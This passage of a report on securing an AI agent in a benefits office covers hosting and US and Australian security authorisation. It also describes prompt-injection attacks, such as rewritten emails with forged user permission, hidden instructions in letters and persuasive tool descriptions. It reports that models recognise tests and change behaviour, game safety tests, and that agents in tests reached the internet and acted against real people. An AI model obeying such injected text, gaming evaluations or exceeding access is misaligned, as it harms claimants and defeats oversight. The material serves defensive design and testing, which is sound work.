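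Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then tested attacks adapted to a particular agent. They used the same email assistant, which the user had asked only to summarise messages. Unchanged emails made Claude Sonnet 4.6 send a reply in 0.67% of cases. A second model rewrote the emails over up to 15 rounds, using the assistant's responses, and had three separate tries at each of 150 scenarios. It succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios. The rewritten emails often contained a forged earlier message in which the user seemed to give permission. The best emails also worked without further changes on GPT-5.4 (63.3%) and Gemini 3 Pro (92.6%).

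The experiment tested a fairly mild action, sending a reply, and no software outside the model checked whether the user had approved it. In the benefits office, the policy decision point would look for an approval in the case system and find none. The experiment therefore measures how far an attacker can mislead the model, but it doesn't measure how much damage a well-designed office would suffer.

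Later models are better at resisting the kind of attack used in the competition. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses a newer benchmark from Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models. The table also gives older results for Opus 4.5, from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and for Opus 4.6, from VentureBeat. Only the last three rows come from the same test.

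| Model | Test | Success on one attempt | Success after repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Strong attacks from Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Controlling a computer screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's 2026 benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's 2026 benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's 2026 benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |

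Anthropic ran the comparison in the last three rows and sells two of the models in it. Results also depend heavily on the setting. With safeguards on, the screen-control attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 57.1% of the time after 200 attempts, but in a coding test without safeguards, none of the 200 attempts succeeded. An office should look for results from tasks like its own, which for the benefits agent means reading documents and calling tools.

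Results from autumn 2026 show further improvement, but some attacks still succeed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test, although it refused openly malicious requests less often than the other models compared. According to Cross, OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct injections but 97.13% of indirect ones, such as those in a letter. The security company PromptArmor's own benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, includes successful attacks on models from every leading provider, among them Gemini 4 Carbon.

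### Why a low rate may still be too high

An attacker needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Someone sending the benefits office one letter each working day would make 100 attempts in about five months, and a group could make them in a day by submitting 100 false claims. If GPT-6 Sol's score means that 2.87% of indirect attacks succeed, 24 independent attempts would have a slightly better than even chance of at least one success.

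Repeated attempts help an attacker less than the formula suggests because real attempts are not fully independent. At 4.7% per attempt, the formula predicts a 99% chance of at least one success against Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts, but the measured figure was 63%. This is probably because some tasks are much harder to attack than others.

But attempts that depend on one another can also help the attacker. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, at least half of those against the Claude and GPT models worked again. An attacker who finds one letter that works can resend it under other names, with far better odds than on the first attempt.

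A low average success rate can also hide how many tasks are vulnerable. Anthropic tested Opus 5 in 40 coding scenarios with attack software that made 200 attempts at each. The software succeeded in 0.56% of attempts, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 scenarios. With extra software that scans tool results for injected instructions, the figures fell to 0.18% and four scenarios. The attack software was trained on earlier models, so software trained against Opus 5 might succeed more often.

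David C points out that attackers usually have to refine their text, and that failed tool calls may reveal the early stages of an attack. If the policy decision point refuses three queries about the same neighbour in a week, someone should read the letters that led to them.

### Will better models solve the problem?

David C thinks that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. He calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, and advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of expecting a product to stop them. He considers fixed rules outside the model the most important safeguards. He fears a repeat of the period when websites adopted databases without protecting them, and data leaked for a decade before safer defaults became common.

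Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give a more formal reason for doubt. Suppose an agent receives a message saying that the user has approved an action, and the agent cannot check whether this is true. The message may be genuine or forged by an attacker. Because the agent sees the same evidence in both cases, it must act with the same probability, q, in each. It therefore carries out the attack with probability q and wrongly refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − q. The two error rates always add up to 1, so making the agent more cautious reduces the first only by increasing the second by the same amount.

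This argument applies however intelligent the model is, but an office can often avoid the problem by giving the agent a way to check claims. If caseworkers record every telephone agreement in the case system, the agent can look for the entry and tell the two situations apart. The proof does not show how often an agent will face claims it cannot check. In a benefits office, many important claims have an official record somewhere, but some, such as who lives in a claimant's home, do not.

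Anthropic's results for Opus 5 are the strongest evidence against accepting CaMeL's loss of ordinary tasks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In the coding test, the attack success rate fell from 7.03% for Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5, both using extended reasoning. If rates keep falling that quickly, successful attacks may become too rare and expensive to be worthwhile for most criminals. An office using CaMeL would then have given up much of the agent's value to prevent very few attacks.

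However, the model reached zero only with software that scans incoming text and other software that blocks dangerous actions. Without them, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time, compared with 0.93% for a smaller model, Sonnet 5. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real ones, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios, at 95% confidence.

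Progress has also been uneven. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an outside review, found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections. An office that relied on the model alone would have to repeat its security tests at every update, and might need to delay one that improved everything else. The Decoder reported that OpenAI, which also has reason to be optimistic about its models, acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

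Wei and Xiong conclude that the system's structure must separate facts that inform a decision from statements that grant permission, because they regard prompt injection as an attack on the information used to authorise an action. For the benefits office, this is the more convincing position on disclosures and payments, where one successful attack can do lasting harm and a fixed rule can usually prevent it. Better models matter more for mistakes that no simple rule covers, such as describing a claimant's circumstances too favourably because a letter persuaded the agent to do so.

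The office can therefore choose how much structure to use for each action. It can enforce the limits on tax queries and addresses in every case, and let the agent change its plan freely while it searches the policy manual. If the office could not tolerate a remaining failure, David C advises that the task may not suit a language model. The cases with a hidden address, described earlier, are an example.

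## Connecting the agent to secure networks and older systems

Fixed rules on tax queries and addresses work only if every call passes through the software that enforces them. An agent with a second route to the tax system could bypass the policy decision point. The office therefore has to decide which machines may connect to one another and where the model runs.

### One request, boundary by boundary

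Suppose the caseworker asks the agent to review the part-time worker's claim. Her laptop sends the request to the agent service, the program that runs the model in a loop. The agent service sends the instructions and the case number to the model host, the computers that run the model. The host returns text containing a tool call, which the agent service passes to a tool gateway. The gateway sits between the agent and every other system, and it contains the enforcement point. If the policy decision point allows the call, the gateway contacts the case system or the tax system, and the result returns by the same route.

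| Boundary | What crosses it | What the software checks |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop to agent service | The caseworker's request | She has logged in on an office device, and the case is hers |
| Agent service to model host | Instructions, case text and tool results | The address belongs to the approved host, and the office allows these fields to leave |
| Agent service to tool gateway | One tool call | The agent's certificate is valid, and the decision point allows the call |
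| Gateway to case system | A read or a proposed status | The case is open, and only the listed fields come back |
| Gateway to tax system | A query about one person's earnings | The tax department checks the names, scope and expiry time in the token |
| Gateway to mail system | One letter | The text matches the approved draft, and the address is the one on file |

The model host has no route to the tax system. An attacker who took over the host could return harmful tool calls, but the gateway would check them like any others. The attacker could also read everything the agent service sends to the host. In this case, the model runs 16 times, once for each of the 15 tool calls and once for the final answer, and each run normally includes the earlier results. The second call fetches the claimant's payslip, so the agent service sends it to the host 14 times.

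### Where the model runs

The office can use a model in an ordinary commercial cloud, in a cloud service that has passed a government security assessment, or on an isolated network with no internet connection.

| Hosting | Data exposure | Model currency | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial cloud | Case text goes to a supplier under its commercial terms | Newest models first | Mostly by use |
| Government-authorised cloud | Case text still goes to a supplier, but an assessor has examined its security | Sometimes the newest models, sometimes older ones | Mostly by use, possibly at a higher price |
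| Isolated network | Case text stays on government-controlled machines, where insiders can still misuse it | Depends on which models the developer will supply and how often staff install them | Mostly fixed, for hardware and staff |

Authorised services can stay close to the latest models. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that agencies could use GPT-5.6, then OpenAI's latest family of models, through an authorised version of ChatGPT Enterprise. Weeks earlier, one of those models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack. A security assessment of a cloud service examines how the supplier protects its systems and its customers' data, but it does not establish how the model will behave when an office gives it tools.

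The cost per run of an isolated installation depends heavily on volume. At 16 runs per case, the benefits agent needs 6,400 runs a day. Suppose each run uses 10,000 tokens and a commercial supplier charges $2 per million tokens, both invented figures. The model would cost $128 a day, or $32,000 over 250 working days. If the authorised cloud version cost a quarter more, the annual bill would be $40,000. An isolated installation with servers and specialist staff might cost $600,000 a year regardless of use, so 15 offices of this size would have to share one to match the authorised cloud's price. For ordinary benefits claims, the authorised cloud is probably the better choice unless the law requires the data to stay on government machines.

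### Security authorisation in the United States

A US federal office needs an authority to operate (ATO), in which a senior official formally accepts the risk of running a system. The office first defines the system's boundary, which here would include the agent service, the gateway and their connections. It then rates the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause as low, moderate or high. The rating determines a starting set of controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. After the office puts these controls in place, an assessor tests them and the official receives the results, including any remaining weaknesses. The official can accept the risk, refuse it or set conditions, such as barring the agent from sending letters until the gateway's log works.

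The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) saves agencies from each assessing the same cloud service from scratch. In June 2026 it released new rules, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls a major overhaul in its summary, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). FedRAMP now issues "certifications" instead of "authorizations", to avoid confusion with an agency's ATO. A certified model host comes with evidence on things like encryption and patching, but that evidence doesn't show whether the benefits office's own gateway would block a query about the neighbour.

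Certifications come in four classes. Classes B, C and D replace the old low, moderate and high levels, and Class A is an entry level for suppliers that plan to qualify for a higher class. Suppliers can apply through the older route, Rev5, until it closes to new applicants on 11 June 2027, or through the newer 20x, which measures a supplier's security by results instead of relying on written descriptions of its controls, as the old process did. The new rules have applied to new 20x certifications since 4 July 2026, and services already certified must generally follow them from January 2027.

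The General Services Administration and FedRAMP gave priority on the newer route to conversational AI services meant for routine use by federal workers, as GSA (2025) announced in August of that year. Suppliers had to show demand within government and be able to meet the pilot's requirements within two months. The second pilot, which was open to these services, ran from November 2025 to March 2026. It drew 14 qualifying submissions, according to FedRAMP (2026), and the first services received pilot authorisations on 6 March.

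Perplexity, which sells an AI search engine, was the first AI company to complete the full Class C process. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reported the certification on 3 November. At that point, ChatGPT had a pilot Class C certification and Google's Gemini for Government had a pilot Class B certification. An Anthropic product was among nearly 100 that had begun the process. No service had a full 20x certification at Class B or Class D. An agency that needs a service certified at Class D, the highest class, therefore cannot yet get one through 20x, although FedRAMP proposed requirements for a Class D pilot on 15 October.

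A company's presence on FedRAMP's public list does not mean that an office can use every feature the company offers. Since October the list has marked pilot certifications separately, and since November it has shown a description and an availability date for each certified service within a product (FedRAMP, 2026). The benefits office can use the list to check whether the certification covers tool calling or only the supplier's chat service.

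Agencies keep some duties after they adopt a certified service. Suppliers must send a quarterly report listing incidents, accepted vulnerabilities and major changes. In a May preview of its rules, FedRAMP (2026) required agencies to notify it if such a report raises concerns serious enough that they may stop using the service, so someone in the benefits office has to read these reports. Suppliers must also notify affected agencies of incidents that harm, or probably harm, the confidentiality or integrity of federal data. The first notice is due within 15 minutes for the more severe incidents in a Class D service, and within one business day for minor ones in Class A or B.

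### When a change requires a new review

An ATO describes a system at one moment, but a supplier may change its models several times a year. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts suppliers' changes by risk and includes AI-specific examples. If a supplier adds a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to any new service, it must notify agencies within ten business days after finishing. If it adds an AI feature that affects federal data in a new way, for example by sending the data to another company or using it for training, it must give at least 30 business days' notice before starting and send its final plans at least ten business days before starting. It must notify agencies again after it finishes the change and after it verifies the result. A change to a different certification class requires a new assessment.

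Until recently, suppliers generally had to give 30 days' notice of any significant change. FedRAMP (2026) said in February that the lighter process would reduce the burden on agencies and give government the latest capabilities "without undue delay". That aim is reasonable for a chatbot, but if the benefits agent switched automatically to a newly added model, it could handle 4,000 cases in the ten business days before the supplier had to tell the office. The office should name an exact model version in its settings and contract, and keep using it until the new one has passed the office's own tests. It also needs to know when the supplier will withdraw the old version.

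The supplier's duties cover only its own service. The office has to decide how to handle changes on its side of the boundary, and it could agree rules such as these with its authorising official.

| Change | Notice from the supplier | What the office should do |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier installs routine patches | None | Continue as normal |
| The supplier adds a model | Within 10 business days afterwards | Stay on the old model until the new one passes its tests |
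| The supplier starts sending federal data to another company | At least 30 business days before | Ask the official to review the risk before the change begins |
| The office gives the agent a seventh tool | None | List the tool's effects, test it and ask the official whether the ATO still covers the agent |
| The office connects a more sensitive data source | None | Rate the system again, which may require a higher class of hosting |

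The notice period is no guarantee either. In an emergency, a supplier may make even a major change first and send the notices later.

### The Australian contrast

Australia leaves more of the judgement to each department. The Australian Signals Directorate publishes the *Information Security Manual*, a catalogue of controls, and endorses independent assessors who examine cloud services against it. An assessor's report describes how well a service meets the controls but does not certify it. The directorate kept a list of certified cloud services until 2020. A department's authorising officer now reads the report and decides whether the service suits the department's data. The head of the directorate or a delegate makes the equivalent decision for top secret systems.

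Both countries' procedures end with a named official accepting the risk of the benefits agent. A US official can start from a central certification, while an Australian official needs staff who can interpret the assessor's report, which may be difficult for a small department. But central certification also makes it easier for an official to approve a service without considering how the department will use it.

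### NIST's unfinished controls for agents

US authorising officials have no finished set of federal controls written for agents. NIST's overlay project page, last updated on 20 October 2026, still listed single-agent and multi-agent systems as "proposed use cases". The only overlay outline on the page was for predictive AI, which forecasts outcomes such as machine failures.

In the outline it prepared for a workshop in January, NIST (2026) plans to publish the volume on agents last, after those on method, predictive AI, generative AI and AI developers. It intended to publish drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June 2026, but in October the project page still had only the outline. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources, so an office that wants an agent before then will have to choose its own controls.

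NIST's outline starts from a list of known attacks on AI and matches each to controls in SP 800-53. It assumes that the organisation already has the standard controls for a moderate-rated system, then adds to them or adapts them for AI. The benefits office could use the same method for attacks that hide instructions in letters. The outline's example controls include least privilege, preventing data from leaving the network, and analysing the impact of changes. A longer list of candidate controls includes isolating processes and restricting inputs to trusted sources.

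The last of these cannot fully apply to an office that must accept letters from the public. The predictive examples, such as forecasting maintenance or screening job applicants, do not involve a model that chooses its own tool calls. The office would have to add its own delegation controls, limits on each call and approval steps.

### What makes older systems difficult

The gateway's checks assume that the systems behind it can cooperate. Suppose the benefits office keeps its claim files in a system from the 1990s, which lacks several controls that the agent needs:

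- **Shared accounts.** All connected programs log in with the same name and password.
- **No rights for individual records.** The account can open every claim or none.
- **Access through screens.** The system has no interface for other programs, so software has to type into its forms and read the results as a person would.
- **No test copy.** The office has only the live system, so a trial update could change a real person's benefits.

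Letting the agent operate the screens itself would be the quickest solution, but it could then do anything the shared account allows, including closing a claim. In the tests described earlier, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 also succeeded most often when it was controlling a screen.

When an agent works through a screen, its failures can be hard to notice. Jordan and colleagues had agents try to reach official pages about birth certificates on public websites, some by reading the page's code and others by working from screenshots. When a website blocked an agent, the only sign to the user was that the task remained unfinished. An old claims system could cause similar confusion if an unexpected message covered the form and the agent treated an empty field as "no earnings".

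### What a narrow gateway can and cannot replace

The office can instead put ordinary software in front of the old system and let the agent request only a few operations. For claim files, these might be "read the application", "read the latest payslip" and "propose a status".

When the agent requests the payslip, the gateway takes the case number from the caseworker's token, not from the model's text. It confirms that the case is open and assigned to her, then logs in with the shared password, which the agent never receives. A fixed script opens the payslip screen, checks that the name and case number match, and copies only the pay, the dates and the employer. The gateway records the names of the caseworker and the agent. If the screen differs from the one the script was written for, the script stops and alerts staff.

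The gateway stores a proposed status in a separate list, and the script enters it into the old system only after the caseworker approves it.

| Missing control | What the gateway supplies | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts | A log with the names of the caseworker and the agent | The old system's log still shows the shared account, and anyone else with the password can bypass the gateway |
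| Rights for each record | A check that the request matches the open case | An attacker who takes over the gateway can reach every claim |
| An interface for programs | Fixed scripts for a few screens | A new screen layout can stop the work |
| A test copy | A simulated system with invented claims | The simulation may lack side effects that nobody documented |

The gateway concentrates risk because it holds a password that gives access to everything in the old system. Its code should therefore be short enough for a reviewer to read in full, and only a few administrators should be able to change the gateway. The office should also change the shared password when it installs the gateway, and block other machines from connecting to the old system wherever it can.

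A gateway will pass on errors in the old system's data, such as a wrong date of birth. It also cannot prevent the side effects of an approved change, which might, for example, cause an overnight program to suspend payments. To trace these effects, the office needs someone who knows the old system well, and that person may be close to retirement.

Old systems may also be too slow. The agent read the part-time worker's claim file four times, which would mean 1,600 reads a day across 400 similar cases. If, for illustration, each read took 20 seconds and the system allowed one session at a time, the reads would take almost nine hours. The gateway could keep the payslip until the case closes, so the agent could check it a second time without another read from the old system. This would reduce the total to under seven hours, but it would create another copy of personal data that the office must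 protect and delete.

### Dividing the network and limiting outward traffic

A gateway protects the old system only if the agent has no other way to reach it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to divide their networks so that one failing agent cannot affect the rest of the network, and to place high-risk agents in separate areas. The benefits office could put the agent service in one network segment, the gateway in a second and the old system in a third. Firewalls would let the agent service connect only to the gateway and the model host. In the agencies' support-ticket scenario, described earlier, this separation would have made it harder for the attacker to reach billing and refunds.

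The agent should also have no write access to its logs, as the agencies recommend. The gateway can send its records to a log server that accepts new entries but lets neither the gateway nor the agent edit old ones.

The agencies list outbound network traffic among the actions that need a person's review. A more practical reading than approving each of the 6,400 daily exchanges with the model host is that a person approves each destination once and the firewall blocks all others. Letters still need individual approval because their content and recipients change. The block should also cover less obvious routes, such as internet address lookups and automatic image loading, because an attacker can hide data in the address that a program requests.

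Data can still leak through approved destinations. The model host normally receives case text, so the firewall cannot detect whether an exchange contains more than it should. The agent service has to remove unneeded fields before it sends anything.

The gateway's passwords and keys belong in a secrets store, a protected system that releases each one only to a program that has proved its identity. The agencies recommend replacing permanent secrets with ones that expire when a job ends. The tax system's tokens already work this way, but the old claims system accepts only its permanent password. The office can limit the risk of a permanent password by releasing it only to the gateway, recording each release and changing it on a schedule. It should also change the password whenever an administrator who could read it leaves.

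### Vetting tools from other suppliers

Suppose the office wants to buy a tool that reads scanned payslips. The tool will receive personal data, and its output will go straight into the model's input, so a compromised version could leak earnings and send the agent instructions. The six agencies also warn of "squatting", in which attackers publish a harmful tool under a name similar to a legitimate tool's, and of tools that download new code while they run.

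The office should also check the tool's description, because an agent chooses tools partly by reading their descriptions. The agencies note that agents more often pick tools with persuasive descriptions. A supplier who wrote "always use this tool first" could receive documents that the office meant for another tool. The office should replace the supplier's text with a plain description in a standard format.

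The agencies recommend a registry of trusted components and a list of approved tools and versions. Before adding the payslip reader, the office could confirm who publishes it, get a list of the software inside it and run it on invented payslips while recording every network address it contacts. The office would then approve only that version, turn off automatic updates and repeat the checks before accepting a new one. If the tool runs as an MCP server, the office must also make sure the server authenticates callers, since many MCP servers do not.

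Since 2 November, FedRAMP's public list has shown which outside services each cloud product relies on, how the product uses them and whether those services are certified. If the payslip reader sent images to an uncertified company, the office could find out before signing the contract.

Freezing versions is risky because an old version may contain a flaw that attackers already know about. Security fixes should go through a shorter set of checks that staff can finish within a day or two, while new features can wait for the full review.

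### Classified and multi-level work

Governments usually keep classified information on separate networks for each level, such as secret and top secret. An agent makes this separation harder because it combines material from many documents. Suppose a defence planner's agent reads a secret report and an unclassified train timetable, then writes a summary. Under the labelling rules described earlier, only people allowed to see both sources may see the summary, so it must stay on the secret network even if most of it came from the timetable.

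The safest arrangement is to run a separate copy of the agent at each classification level, with its own memory, logs and credentials. Unclassified documents can move up to the secret copy through a controlled transfer point. Anything moving down needs a review, usually by a person as well as software, because a filter alone could miss classified information that the model has reworded.

Isolation also only partly solves prompt injection. An instruction hidden in an unclassified document can enter the secret network when the document is transferred. The agent may be unable to send anything out, but it could still alter a plan or delete a file inside the network. An agent on a classified network therefore needs the same limits on each call as one in a benefits office.

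Most of what the US Defense Department has disclosed about its large-scale use of agents concerns GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. Konkel and Kelley (2026), in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*, describe the platform's models as available for sensitive but unclassified work. ChatGPT did not arrive until 31 August, when it and Grok joined Google's Gemini, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. In September, Harper (2026) reported on the platform's growth in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*.

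Staff can also build their own agents there. The Google-sponsored Defense One article *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies* reports that they created more than 40,000 in the first week after Google's design tool became available, and have deployed over half a million since. The department's chief AI officer had expected a handful. These numbers measure adoption, not what each agent is allowed to access or how often agents go wrong.

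Vetting each agent individually looks impractical at this scale. As a hypothetical example, reviewing 500,000 agents at 15 minutes each would take 125,000 hours, or about 70 people working for a year. A platform of that size needs limits built into the tools and data connections that all its agents share, with individual review reserved for agents that can change records or send information out.

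Two other defence projects involve more sensitive decisions. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, notes continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents. If the options arrive within seconds but the commander needs several minutes to check the sources, the time the tool can safely save depends on how long that check takes.

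The department is also starting a pilot that uses AI to manage classification. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports that the department blamed outdated procedures in a memo for "dysfunction" that endangers its mission. Faster classification could help staff share information they need. But if the AI marks a secret document as unclassified, an agent on the lower network could retrieve it without breaking any rule.

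## Testing the agent and widening its access in stages

Before the benefits agent handles a live claim, the office needs to know whether the surrounding software blocks what it should and how often the agent gets a case wrong. The policy decision point should give the same ruling for the same call in the same circumstances, so even one wrong ruling is a fault that needs fixing. The model may read a payslip correctly nine times and misread it on the tenth, so the office can only estimate how often it fails.

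### The test plan

The office can run its tests in the order below, because simulated attacks are of little use until the agent can answer an ordinary letter.

| Test | Example for the benefits agent | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normal cases | A claimant with one employer reports shorter hours | The right status, and a letter with the right figures and rule |
| Edge cases | A five-week payslip, or a change of hours on the day the backdating rule changed | The right answer, or a referral to a caseworker |
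| Hostile inputs | The white-type instruction, or the false telephone agreement | No forbidden call goes through, and the draft treats the agreement as unconfirmed |
| Failed tools | The tax system times out or returns an empty field | The agent reports the gap and does not guess the earnings |
| Attempts to exceed permissions | A fifth tax query, a second letter or an expired token | The software refuses every attempt |

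The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend basing test scenarios on the threats an organisation expects, and including edge cases. They also suggest collecting several responses to the same prompt to show the full range of an agent's behaviour. The office could test the agent on the five-week payslip 20 times. An agent that catches the problem in only 17 of those runs would probably have passed a single test.

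Staff can easily forget to test how the agent handles failed tools, because the office's systems will probably be working on the day of the test. Testers have to cause these failures on purpose, which is known as chaos testing. They might empty the earnings field and see whether the agent writes "no earnings" in the letter. When an attack using a hostile input fails, they should rewrite the input and try again.

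Testers should send forbidden calls directly to the gateway, because the model might never generate a request for a neighbour's earnings, and the rule against it would go untested. They should test each limit with one call just inside it and one just outside, such as the fourth and fifth tax queries when the limit is four.

### From invented records to live files

The office should first run all five kinds of test on synthetic records, which are invented claims in a copy of the system, so that a mistake harms nobody. It must check for itself that the copy is sealed off from real systems. In the four incidents of unauthorised access that Anthropic found in its transcripts, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Before each round of tests, staff should try to reach an outside address and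 the real mail system from the test machine, and confirm that both attempts fail.

Watching the tests as they run also helps. After agents in its hacking exercise acted against real people, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A benefits office would be testing something much less dangerous, but the agent could still send a real claimant an invented letter.

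Next, the agent can process copies of the day's real claims while caseworkers handle the originals as usual, without seeing the agent's results. A senior caseworker then examines every case where the two disagree, without knowing which result came from the agent. She should also check some cases where they agree, because the agent and the caseworker may both have missed the same five-week payslip.

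In the third setting, the agent reads live files and shows the caseworker the relevant figures and rules, but she still writes the letter and sets the status. The agent's mistakes can now affect a claimant for the first time, so a Canadian federal office would need to complete its impact assessment before this stage.

### What a run without failures shows

Suppose the agent handles 300 randomly chosen cases in the parallel run without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At a rate of 1%, the chance is

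0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A higher rate would make a clean run even less likely, so the office can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is no more than about 1%. For larger samples, dividing three by the number of clean cases gives nearly the same upper bound as the exact calculation. The true rate may be far lower, but the test cannot rule out four failures a day in an office that handles 400 cases daily.

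| Cases without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 4 a day |
| 1,200 | 0.25% | 1 a day |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 1 in a five-day week |

One failure in the 300 cases would raise the bound to about 1.6%, or six failures a day. To bring the bound back to 1%, the office would need about 473 cases with only one failure.

These figures assume that the 300 cases are representative and independent. Synthetic records are not representative because a tester chose what to put in them, and neither are cases that staff picked as typical. Running 30 cases ten times each does not give 300 independent trials. Graders also have to recognise failures. If they catch only half of the agent's mistakes, 300 cases with no recorded failures give an upper bound of about 2% on the failure rate.

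A good overall result can also hide a weakness in a small group of cases. If 5% of claims involve an unusual pay period, a sample of 300 will contain about 15 of them. With no failures in those 15 cases, the upper bound on the failure rate for that group is 18%. The office receives 20 such claims a day, so the agent could get three or four of them wrong. The office needs a separate, larger sample of any group where mistakes would be especially harmful.

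The office should also set the sample size in advance. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting through a batch of 300 without a failure. If the office keeps testing the same agent on fresh batches until it passes one, the agent has a 63% chance of passing within 20 batches. Earlier failures should still count unless someone has found the cause and changed the agent.

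None of this arithmetic applies when an attacker chooses the input. Suppose the agent obeys a hidden instruction only when it is worded in one unusual way. A random sample of claims will almost certainly not contain that wording, but an attacker who discovers it can use it in every letter. The office has to judge its protection against attackers from the hostile tests and from what the agent could do if an attack succeeded.

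### When the model recognises a test

Even representative cases can mislead if the agent behaves differently under test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when the institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives the same figure.

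The model was right to be suspicious, but the figure does not show how often its suspicion changed what it did, or how often it suspects a test in ordinary work. If it were just as suspicious in ordinary work, the suspicion alone would not make test results misleading.

Anthropic's audit comes closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. Awareness of being tested appeared to shape a definite choice in 43% of the audit's transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about how those choices changed, or in which direction. Buying a model from another country may not avoid the problem. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within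 a few months.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models it compared behaved worse in safety tests than in similar real use at OpenAI. This is the reverse of the natural fear that agents behave well in tests and badly afterwards. The comparison covered long tasks in which an agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. The gaps were largest in the models that most often misstated what the test was measuring. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving them in opposite directions.

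A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) points to the danger that most people expect, which is that a model behaves better when it is told it is being tested. The test tempted models to take a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The result, which peralice calls very tentative, is still compatible with the OpenAI study, because the added line told the model roughly what the test was measuring.

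A benefits office should therefore expect test results to be wrong in either direction. It can reduce the error by making synthetic claims look real, with crooked scans, spelling mistakes and earnings that are not round numbers. The parallel run helps more, because its claims are real. The six security agencies also suggest varying the timing of tests and whether other agents are present.

The office can then compare the agent's behaviour before and after it goes live. Suppose the decision point refused two forbidden calls in 1,000 parallel cases but 15 in the first 1,000 live ones. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, so the office should return the agent to parallel running and find out why. The limit on tax queries applies whether or not the model treats the situation as a test.

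### Criteria for moving up and moving back

The six agencies recommend increasing an agent's access and autonomy in phases, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or roll them back. An office should write down its criteria for these decisions before it sees any results. The Cabinet Office's *Test, Learn and Grow Playbook* (2026), which advises British public bodies on trying out new services, recommends deciding in advance what evidence would lead a team to continue, change the idea, pause or stop. This guards against giving too much weight to early good results, or continuing a project because of the time already spent on it.

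The criteria below are invented. A serious failure means exposing another person's data or making an error that would wrongly lower someone's support if nobody caught it.

| New access | Evidence the office needs first | What moves the agent back |
|---|---|---|
| Reading live files | The software refused every forbidden call in the tests, and 300 parallel cases had no serious failure | Any read outside the open case |
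| Drafting letters | 1,200 live cases without a serious failure, and no more wrong figures than in caseworkers' own work | Another person's data in a draft, or wrong figures in over 3% of a week's drafts |
| Proposing a status | Four weeks of drafts with wrong figures in 3% or fewer, and caseworkers catching at least 90% of planted mistakes | Caseworkers catching fewer than 80% of planted mistakes in a month |
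| Sending approved letters | 6,000 live cases without a serious failure | Any letter that goes to the wrong person or differs from the approved draft |

Later stages require stronger evidence because a sent letter is harder to undo than a mistaken search. The Cabinet Office likewise advises matching evidence to the size of the decision. Even at the last stage, a caseworker approves each letter.

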